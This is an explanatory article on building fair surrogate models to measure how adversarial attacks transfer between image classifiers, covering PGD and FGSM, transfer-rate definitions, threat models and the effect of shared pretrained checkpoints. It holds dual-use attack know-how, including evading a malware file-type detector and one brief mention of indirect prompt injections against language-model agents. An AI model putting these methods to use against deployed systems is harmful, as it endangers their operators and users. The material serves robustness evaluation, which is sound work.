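# Building fair surrogate models to measure how adversarial attacks transfer

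## What a transfer test measures and what a surrogate is for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported that an example computed on one network often fools a second, separately trained network. This is called transfer. A transfer test measures how often it happens between two particular models, and testers use the result to estimate the danger from attackers who cannot see inside the model they attack.

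In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

Such a small change can have a large effect because an image has many pixels. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and each input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so *n* is about 150,000.

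### Computing the attack

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem:

$$x^{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(f(x'), y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *x′* a candidate image. *L* is the loss, which training lowers by changing the model's weights. It is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The expression under "arg max" limits the search to the epsilon ball, the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

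The usual way to solve the problem approximately is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel, which direction raises the loss and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and Π clips any pixel outside the epsilon ball back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better.

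The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, is the one-step version. It moves every pixel by the whole budget, *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*L*). It takes less computation than the multi-step version and is weaker on the model that supplies the gradient, but it can be stronger on other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with a budget of 16/255 and tried the images on a VGG-16, an older design. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and the VGG-16 on 54.6%. An attack with ten smaller steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but the VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because it had overfitted to the ResNet-50. A high score on the model that supplies the gradient is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work on other models.

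All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label, say "gibbon", and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues tested one that succeeded on every image against the ResNet-50 but on only 6.2% of them against the VGG-16.

### Victim and surrogate, source and target

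The victim is the model under study, to which the tester has full (white-box) access. The surrogate is a second model that the tester builds or picks to stand in for one that somebody else holds. In a given run, the source is the model on which the tester computes the attack, and the target is the model on which the tester then tries it. Much of the literature merges these two pairs of terms. For Wang and colleagues, the surrogate is always the source and the victim is always the target, which is clear enough as long as attacks run in only one direction.

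Transfer tests can run in either direction between a surrogate and a victim model, but the usual threat is an attack computed on the surrogate and used against the victim. Suppose a company keeps its classifier's weights secret and wants to know how well an outsider could attack it. The outsider would train or download another model, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the classifier. The tester imitates this by computing the attack on a surrogate and trying it on the victim, which here is the company's classifier. Which surrogate is fair depends on what the outsider is assumed to know.

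If the victim's weights are public, attackers could use them to prepare attacks on other people's systems. To test this risk, the tester computes the attack on the victim and tries it on surrogates that represent those unseen systems. *MissClick* (2026) includes a test of this kind for models that read a screenshot and return the point on the screen to click. It computes altered screenshots on one victim model and tries them on another without further adjustment.

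The rate at which attacks transfer from one model to another does not determine the rate in the reverse direction. For three pairs of models, the table shows the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target. Adversarial training, in the second row, means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

| Model A | Model B | A to B | B to A | Source of the figures |
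|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | Larger digit classifier, same training images | 26.2% | 6.25% | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Ordinary digit classifier | Adversarially trained digit classifier | 19.6% | 40.9% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas (screen clicking) | UGround (screen clicking) | 17.01% | 38.56% | *MissClick* |

The gap also depends on the budget. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to the digits in the first row by more than half, the two figures rose to 98% and 96%. Random noise of the same size fooled either model less than 3% of the time.

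### The transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of attacks computed on the source model that succeed on the target model. For *N* untargeted attacks,

$$\mathrm{TR}(s \to t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_t(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\big]$$

where each adversarial example comes from the source model *s*, *f*ₜ is the target model, and the bracket counts 1 if the target gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the bracket counts 1 only when the target gives the chosen label. The same sum with the source model in place of the target gives the white-box success rate.

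Published papers use other fractions under similar names. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only the examples that fooled the source and reports the share of them that also fool the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports the share of all inputs that fool both models. If 800 of 1,000 attacks fool the source, 400 fool the target and 360 fool both, the formula above gives 40%, Gu and colleagues' version gives 45% and the joint count gives 36%.

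The formula also counts mistakes the target would have made anyway as successes, unless the tester first drops the images that either model gets wrong without an attack. Testers also compare the transfer rate with the target's own white-box success rate, because a transfer rate of 40% means something different when the target is hard to fool even with full access.

### Why attacks transfer at all

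A little arithmetic shows what transfer requires. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the pixels, and *g*ₜ the target's. FGSM on the source adds ε sign(*g*ₛ) to the image, and for small ε the target's loss then changes by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$$

where *i* runs over the pixels. If the sum is positive and large enough, the target makes a mistake too. The two gradients need not match; they need only agree in sign on enough of the pixels that matter to the target. Swapping the two models gives a different sum, because the sizes now come from the other gradient, so unequal transfer is no surprise. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related point: similar decision boundaries cannot be the whole explanation of transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not.

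Gradients agree because models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar things. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled the other 5.9% of the time in one direction and 8.2% in the other, compared with a little over 2% for random noise. When the changes to the images were larger, the rates rose to 43% and 27%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks they studied behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. To check this, they took adversarial examples that fooled both a deep network and a simple linear-type classifier, and found that the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

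Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the adversarial directions around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models can share a significant part of it. They also constructed cases in which transfer fails, so it is common but not guaranteed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces transfer to brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can flip. Architectures that learned better from a training set built from one model's brittle features were also fooled more often by that model's adversarial examples.

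On this account, anything that makes two models learn the same features will raise the transfer rate between them. Shared training data does this, and so do shared weights, which are now very common.

### How two models come to share weights

Developers usually train models in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a large, general dataset. The developer saves the resulting weights in a file called a checkpoint and often publishes it. Fine-tuning starts from that checkpoint and continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

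The new task normally has its own labels, so the developer replaces the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into a score for each label. Some developers train only the head and leave the rest of the network unchanged. In an early example, Szegedy and colleagues took a network trained without labels on about 10 million YouTube images, trained a car detector on its final features, and found adversarial examples for the combined network.

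Training also involves chance. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that they are not independent models. The researchers trained twelve digit classifiers that differed only in the seed and had them classify images jointly. Adversarial examples computed against all twelve produced a joint error rate of 91.1%, and examples computed against just one still produced 87.9%.

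### One attack, two answers

In an invented example, a tester wants to know how well outsiders could attack a road-sign classifier, the victim, which its makers fine-tuned from a public checkpoint. The tester runs PGD on the same 1,000 photographs with surrogate A and surrogate B, using the same budget for both, and tries both sets of images on the victim. The images from A fool it 910 times and those from B 140 times.

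The transfer rate is 91% with surrogate A and 14% with surrogate B. The first figure suggests that keeping the victim's weights secret gives almost no protection, and the second suggests that it protects rather well. Neither conclusion is justified until the tester reports how the surrogates were made. Surrogate A was trained from the same checkpoint and on the same road-sign photographs as the victim, with a different seed. Surrogate B started from random weights and was trained on photographs that the victim's makers never used.

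A is too close to the victim, at least if real attackers would not know which checkpoint to start from. Much of what it measures is white-box success, so it overstates the danger. We can't tell from the 14% figure alone whether B is a fair stand-in for a real attacker's model or a poor classifier that no competent attacker would use. If it is a poor classifier, it understates the danger.

Measured accuracy can vary just as widely with the choice of surrogate. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD computed on the classifier itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy that used the same training method, and 86.0% when the copy was trained without adversarial examples.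 A tester who used only this last copy would have concluded that the classifier was almost immune to the attack.

A surrogate with a different architecture from the target may still be too similar to it. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) measured transfer across 144 source-target pairs of twelve image classifiers. It found that success depended heavily on how the source and target matched, but that their architectures did not reliably predict the match. For example, attacks transferred readily between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

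A surrogate can be accurate on ordinary images and still be too weak, because its strength depends on whether attacks computed on it transfer to the victim. Testing a defended victim therefore seems to require a defended surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy on average against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but 13.16% against attacks from adversarially trained ones. Existing benchmarks have relied on undefended surrogates, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the resulting error. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

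Something similar happens outside image classification. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) draws on a public competition in which people hid instructions in material that language-model agents would read. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models transferred to other models far better than attacks that worked on models that were easy to attack.

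## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

A tester cannot judge whether a surrogate is distinct enough from the victim without first writing down what the attacker is assumed to know, which security researchers call a threat model. In the road-sign example, surrogate A shared the victim's checkpoint and training photographs. A is too close to the victim if the victim's makers keep both secret, but if they have published both, A is the model a competent attacker would build.

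Researchers use "black-box" for different amounts of attacker knowledge, so the label alone does not specify what the attacker knows. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark called TA-Bench, in which the attacker knows the victim's training data but nothing else about the victim. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) also gives its black-box attacker a labelled training set, and trains the main surrogate on the same portion of the data as the targets. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the training data nor how many classes the victim has. A surrogate trained on the victim's own data would therefore be allowed in TA-Bench but not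 in Jalwana and colleagues' setting.

A usable threat model covers six things that a surrogate can share with its victim: weights, architecture, training data, label set, training recipe and input preprocessing. It also states whether the attacker can send inputs to the victim and see the outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to sort 164 published attacks. Transfer tests normally assume that the attacker cannot query the victim.

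The surrogate should share something with the target model only if the attacker could have it. Withholding something the attacker does have is also a mistake, because it makes the surrogate weaker than the attacker's own model.

### Weights

Companies usually keep the weights of their trained models private, but not always. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Gmail was running the exact weights Google had published. They could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. An attacker who has the weights needs no surrogate, so the right test is a white-box one.

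More often the attacker lacks the finished weights but can download the checkpoint the target's developers started from. The surrogate may then start from that checkpoint too, but not from weights the developers produced later. If the attacker cannot identify the checkpoint, the surrogate needs different pretrained weights. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning is not enough, because both models would still start from the same checkpoint.

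Even with fully separate weights, the result depends partly on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 networks of one design on the same photographs, using two as surrogates and 100 as targets. The two surrogates differed only in their random starting weights, yet their results agreed at a level of just 0.8 or so. This is a reason to build more than one surrogate for each kind of attacker.

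### Architecture

Outsiders can often find out or guess a victim model's architecture. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) points out that many companies discuss the types of model they use but keep their labelled data private. The paper's attacker knows almost nothing about the victim, but the paper still lets the surrogate have the victim's architecture because so many developers use the same few designs.

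An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture may therefore pick it by chance. The tester should choose several common architectures without checking which one the victim uses, and need not exclude that one. No single architecture seems to be the best choice. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on commercial image services run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, and no surrogate architecture did best across them. Using a different architecture also does not make a surrogate independent of the victim, as the easy transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin showed.

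### Training data

If the target model's makers used a public dataset and said so, anyone can get the data. If they collected their own images, only insiders and suppliers have them, and an outsider must gather others. To represent an outsider, the tester must therefore train the surrogate on separately collected images.

An attacker and a victim who train on separate halves of one dataset still have overlapping data, as Suya and colleagues define it. They define overlap by the distribution the images come from, meaning the kinds of images and how often each kind appears, rather than by whether the two sets share files. By this definition, the two digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of one collection had completely overlapping data. An attacker who photographs road signs in another country with a different camera would have data that overlaps much less with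 the victim's.

Data can also overlap indirectly. An attacker who downloads a model pretrained on images like the victim's training images benefits from those images without having access to them, so the tester has to check the surrogate's pretraining data as well as its fine-tuning data.

Suya and colleagues argue that, in practice, attackers can probably get plenty of data somewhat similar to the victim's. The researchers found no published attack designed for that situation.

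### Label set

Some services publish their labels, and others reveal them through their answers. A malware author may have neither source, and antivirus products differ widely in the malware families they recognise. Richards and colleagues also give the example of a hospital model that judges pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs could collect photographs and train a surrogate, but would not know which of many medical definitions of pain the hospital had used.

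The attacker and the victim may use different labels for the same object. When Mao and colleagues submitted a photograph of a baseball to Amazon's service, it returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. If the attacker does not know the label set, the tester should write the surrogate's labels from a description of the task, without copying the victim's list.

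### What happens when data and labels differ

Jalwana and colleagues checked how earlier researchers had tested 18 attacks. In all 18 cases the surrogate and the target had overlapping labels, and in 16 they also had overlapping training data.

To run a test without this help, they downloaded about 2 million images from Flickr and Google, using ImageNet's class names as search terms. They selected 25 classes of things found outdoors and removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which left about 1,000 training images per class. They trained surrogates with 2, 14 or 25 classes. The targets were three ordinary ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes each.

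The attack came from a generator, a network that learns to turn random noise into small changes that fool the surrogates on many different images. The researchers trained each generator against several surrogates at once, then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average. For comparison, they repeated the test with ImageNet classifiers as the surrogates, so that surrogate and target shared both training data and classes. (The paper describes the largest set of surrogates as having 25 classes in the text and 24 in the results.)

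| Surrogates attacked together | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, 24 classes | Shared data, 1,000 shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing raised the damage in every row, by about 4 points in the top row and by 10 to 14 in the others. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the data and classes leads researchers to overestimate transfer. This is probably right, but the experiment does not show which kind of knowledge is responsible, because moving to the right-hand column changes the surrogates' training images, the generator's training images, and the number of classes (from 24 to 1,000) all at once.

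The number of classes may matter a good deal. With separate data, the three surrogates in the top row lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.6 points when they had two classes each and by 53.9 points when they had 24. That 20-point increase is much larger than the 4 points gained by moving to shared data and classes. But each extra class also added about 1,000 training images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one variable either. The "pure black-box" test also kept some overlap, since 15 of the 25 labels were ImageNet labels.

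Richards and colleagues had already separated the effects of shared classes and shared images. They varied the proportion of each that the surrogate and victim had in common, while training every model on the same total number of images. They averaged five runs for each combination and correlated each factor with the victim's drop in accuracy.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
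|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attacks clearly transferred more when the models shared images. On CIFAR-10 they transferred less, and the researchers could not explain why. Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. The perturbation budget was very large (0.3 of the pixel range, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), and even the "unshared" images came from the same dataset. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in other settings, and a tester can't correct a result obtained with shared data by subtracting a published gap.

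Attacks can transfer even when the two models have no labels in common. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "small vehicle" and "large vehicle". They assigned 15 to the attacker's models and the other 15 to the target models. To make a target model classify an image as "large vehicle", a label the attacker's models did not have, they pushed the image towards "small vehicle". They chose "small vehicle" by running ordinary images from the attacker's classes through the target model and recording its predictions.

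With a budget of 16/255, an attack on the models' output layer produced the chosen label only 6.2% of the time, averaged over six targets, while an attack on the internal features did so 65.3% of the time. The method worked less well when the two sets of classes had less in common, with a best result of 44.8% for "large vehicle" with "train" as the stand-in. Separate labels therefore don't guarantee low transfer, although it helped this attacker that both sets of models learned from ImageNet photographs. The attacker also needed a few answers from the target, which a strict transfer test would not allow.

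### Training recipe

The training recipe includes the optimiser, the learning rate, the data augmentation and any adversarial training. Outsiders know it if the makers have published a paper or their code, but for commercial services they usually know none of it. When the recipe is unknown, the tester should not copy the victim's settings.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training recipe but suspects that its makers used adversarial training could train a surrogate the same way. This makes the attack on such a victim much stronger, as the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues showed. To model this attacker, the tester should choose the settings of a defended surrogate independently of the victim's.

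### Input preprocessing

Most systems resize, crop or otherwise alter an image before the model receives it. Few outsiders know the details, and many researchers have left this step out of their tests. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues measured its effect using adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The victim models' average accuracy was 86.16% without the usual resizing and cropping and 87.79% with them.

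The difference looks small because this attack rarely worked. The error rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, so nearly one in eight of the attack's apparent successes disappeared. Other systems may be more sensitive. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks on Magika transferred much less when the attacker did not know the details of its preprocessing.

The victim should keep its preprocessing during the test, but the attack should not use it. Li and colleagues recommend resizing each image to the surrogate's default size without cropping.

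### Matching the surrogate to the attacker

The table lists the requirements for the surrogate under three common assumptions about the attacker. If the target model's makers have published anything else, such as their dataset, the surrogate may share that too.

| Attacker | What the surrogate may share | Minimum difference from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the public base checkpoint | The checkpoint and its architecture | A separate fine-tuning run, with separately collected task images and an independently chosen label list, recipe and preprocessing |
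| Knows only the task | The general subject of the labels, and an architecture picked without consulting the victim | All of the above, and different pretrained weights |
| Knows nothing | Only what an attacker might hit on by chance, such as a popular architecture | All of the above, and pretraining images from a different source, with labels not written for the victim's task |

Even Jalwana and colleagues let the attacker assume that the target can label the image, since otherwise no one could count an attack as a success. Saying that the attacker "knows nothing" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

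The tester can also give the attacker extra knowledge by accident. Someone who builds ten surrogates and keeps the one whose attacks work best on the victim has used feedback that the attacker would not get. Tuning the attack against the victim causes the same problem. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this by choosing their attack settings using only the models on the attacker's side.

### How strict the test should be

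Several of these researchers want stricter tests. Richards and colleagues ask when an attacker would ever know nothing about a model and yet have its exact training data. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that testing models trained on the same benchmark has made transfer look easier than it is. Their case is strongest for claims about unknown systems. If the surrogates stand for other companies' private classifiers but share a checkpoint with the victim only for convenience, measured transfer will be too high.

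For an attack on one particular victim, requiring the surrogate to be fully independent of the victim can be too strict. Mao and colleagues note that training on a very large dataset is expensive, so attackers may fine-tune a public pretrained model instead. The victim's makers have the same reason to fine-tune, and may well choose the same checkpoint. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, say that real attackers tend to have partial knowledge. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, found that knowing the checkpoint is about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about the target except its weights. A test that allows only independent surrogates would miss this attacker and understate the danger.

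If the victim model comes from a public checkpoint, it is safer to assume that the attacker has that checkpoint. Keeping the checkpoint's name secret gives limited protection when only a few are popular, because an attacker can prepare adversarial examples on each of them. The makers would need a good reason to rule out this attacker.

A tester can also run both kinds of test. Cox and Bunzel propose using at least one surrogate that is very similar to the victim and at least one that is not, though they do not try the procedure on a real model. For the road-sign classifier, this would mean reporting one transfer rate for an attacker who has the checkpoint and another for an attacker who knows only the task. The tester should not average the two rates, since the average would not describe either attacker.

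## How a shared pretrained checkpoint raises the transfer rate

An attacker who has the pretrained checkpoint the victim started from usually does better than one who knows only the task, even when both use the same attack, because models that start from the same weights keep some of the same features through later training. Researchers measure this advantage by keeping the attack the same and changing the models' starting weights. Three groups did this in 2020, using digits, everyday photographs and medical images.

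### Separate starts, a common start and direct descent

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of digit classifiers in three ways, called Scratch, CommonInit and Fine-tune. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (handwritten digits from US mail), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and SynDigits (computer-generated digits). In the case below, the source model classifies MNIST and the target model classifies USPS. The attack is always FGSM, computed on the source model with a budget of 0.125.

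| Regime | Source model | Target model | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Random start, trained on MNIST | Random start, trained on USPS | Over 80% |
| CommonInit | Starts from an SVHN classifier, trained further on MNIST | Starts from the same SVHN classifier, trained further on USPS | 70.59% |
| Fine-tune | Trained on MNIST | Starts from the finished source model, trained further on USPS | 17.53% |

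Starting the target from the same pretrained checkpoint as the source lowered the target's accuracy by more than 9 points, and fine-tuning it directly from the source lowered it by more than 62. The attack on the Fine-tune target was computed on its weights before training on USPS changed them, yet it still worked on most images.

The regimes differ in the data the source and target share, as well as the weights. Both CommonInit models have learned from SVHN, and the Fine-tune target has learned from the source's MNIST images. Models built from the same public checkpoint also share both starting weights and training data.

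Zhang and colleagues also found a case where sharing a checkpoint did not increase transfer. The source model classified SVHN, the target model classified SynDigits, and both started from an MNIST classifier. MNIST is much simpler than the other two datasets, so later training may have overwritten most of what the models learned from it.

The size of the budget is uncertain by a factor of two. The paper's code, HKUST-KnowComp's *White-box and Black-box Attacks for Transfer Learning*, takes budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, so 0.125 evidently stands for 32/255. But the researchers rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the usual range of 0 to 1. If the budget applies to the rescaled images, it is about 16/255 on the usual scale. The instructions published with the code don't specify which scale applies. The comparison between regimes holds either way, but comparing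 these accuracies with another paper's results requires checking the scale first.

### Measuring transfer against the white-box attack

To compare pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues defined a ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w}$$

Here *a*_b is the target's accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the source, and *a*_w is its accuracy on examples computed on the target itself. A lower γ means more transfer. If the white-box attack leaves a target with 20% accuracy and transferred examples leave it with 80%, γ is 3. If transferred examples also leave it with 20%, γ is 0, and the attack works as well without access to the target as with it.

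A negative γ would mean that examples computed on another model do more damage than examples computed on the target. This can't be true of the best attack in each setting, because an attacker with full access to the target could also use the other model's examples. A negative γ may therefore mean only that the white-box attack was weak. One-step FGSM is often weak, as Wang and colleagues showed in their ResNet-50 test. It takes a single large step in a direction computed at the original image, and by the end of the step that direction may no longer raise the loss.

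γ can also change when transfer does not. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models resist white-box FGSM better than models trained from scratch, which raises *a*_w and lowers γ. If transferred examples leave two targets with 50% accuracy each, but the white-box attack leaves one with 20% and the other with 40%, their γ values are 1.5 and 0.25. A stronger white-box attack causes a different problem: PGD can push *a*_w close to zero, where γ becomes enormous or undefined. It is safer to report both accuracies.

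### Shared weights and shared features

A shared checkpoint could help the attacker because the two models start from the same weights, or because they learned similar features from the same pretraining images. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 classifiers on eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue, starting some from ImageNet-pretrained weights and others from random weights. The source and target models always trained on the same medical images.

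The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the classifier scores every diseased image below every healthy one. The figures are averages over FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5/255.

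| Target's start | Source's start | Architectures | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Random | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
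| Random | Random | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

On eye photographs, attacks crafted on a pretrained source model reduced the AUC of a pretrained target with the same architecture from 0.94 to zero, while attacks crafted on a randomly initialized source reduced it only to 0.80. Shared weights cannot explain all of this effect. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have no weights in common, yet attacks crafted on a pretrained model of one architecture still cut the AUC of a pretrained model of the other to 0.24. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that the models also keep features they learned from ImageNet. This is one reason a surrogate with a different architecture can still be too similar to the victim.

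The tissue slides gave a different pattern. Attacks transferred better between two randomly started models (0.41) than between two pretrained ones (0.61), where lower numbers mean more successful attacks. Pretraining had not improved accuracy on this task, and Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models keep more of their pretraining when it helps them more. Sharing a checkpoint still helped the attacker, since attacks on a pretrained target worked better from a pretrained source of the same architecture (0.61) than from a randomly started one (0.71).

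The effect also persisted when the two models trained on separate task data. In another test, the target trained on 3,906 eye photographs and the source on about 39,000 others. When both models had the same architecture and started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With random initialization, AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, although the target hardly worked even before the attack.

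Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. This gave 3,540 source-target pairs. To isolate the effect of one property, they compared pairs that shared it with pairs that did not, while holding the other relevant properties fixed.

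The experiments used two attacks with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several methods. CW-EOT computes each step on slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer rate.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
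| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

These are large effects, given that the average transfer rate over all pairs was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. Most comparisons behind the pretraining row involve two different architectures, so much of the effect here must also come from features rather than weights. The ranking depends on the attack. With AutoAttack alone, architecture would appear to matter most and training data hardly at all. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much these figures vary between training runs.

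Mamede and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which excluded any source with the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. They counted an image as a success if either attack worked from any remaining source, and the success rate averaged 64.48%. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker would not know in advance which source to use. The test still allowed sources with the target's kind of pretraining, so they were not fully independent of the target.

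### How much fine-tuning undoes

In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested how attack success depends on whether a target's makers train only a new head or the whole network. They computed attacks on a public ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using no information about the targets' tasks. The attack alters an image so that one value in the network's last feature layer becomes very large. The table shows how often the altered images fooled classifiers that had labelled the originals correctly.

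| How the target was made | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 96.06% | 96.47% | 92.49% | 88.95% | 86.40% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.36% | 50.33% | 73.75% | 54.75% | 14.07% |
| Full fine-tuning with DELTA | 95.65% | 58.83% | 93.51% | 79.71% | 43.65% |
| Random start | 5.99% | 6.14% | 5.82% | 6.73% | 3.00% |

The budget was 0.4 of the pixel range (102/255), which makes the changes to the images easy to see, so the absolute rates don't indicate how well subtle attacks would transfer. However, the same attack seldom fooled networks with no connection to the checkpoint (bottom row), so the large budget was not enough by itself. Those networks were less accurate than the fine-tuned ones on every task (51.9% against 77.2% on human actions), but the success rates count only images that a network classified correctly before the attack.

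Full fine-tuning lowered transfer on every task, from 7 points on dogs to 72 on flowers. The drop probably varies because some tasks require the network to change more than others. On dogs, full fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than a new head alone (81.8% against 84.2%), which suggests that the pretrained features already suited the task. On flowers, it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.7%. The DELTA row supports this explanation. DELTA, a form of fine-tuning that penalises the network for moving away from its pretrained features, made the attacks transfer better on all five tasks.

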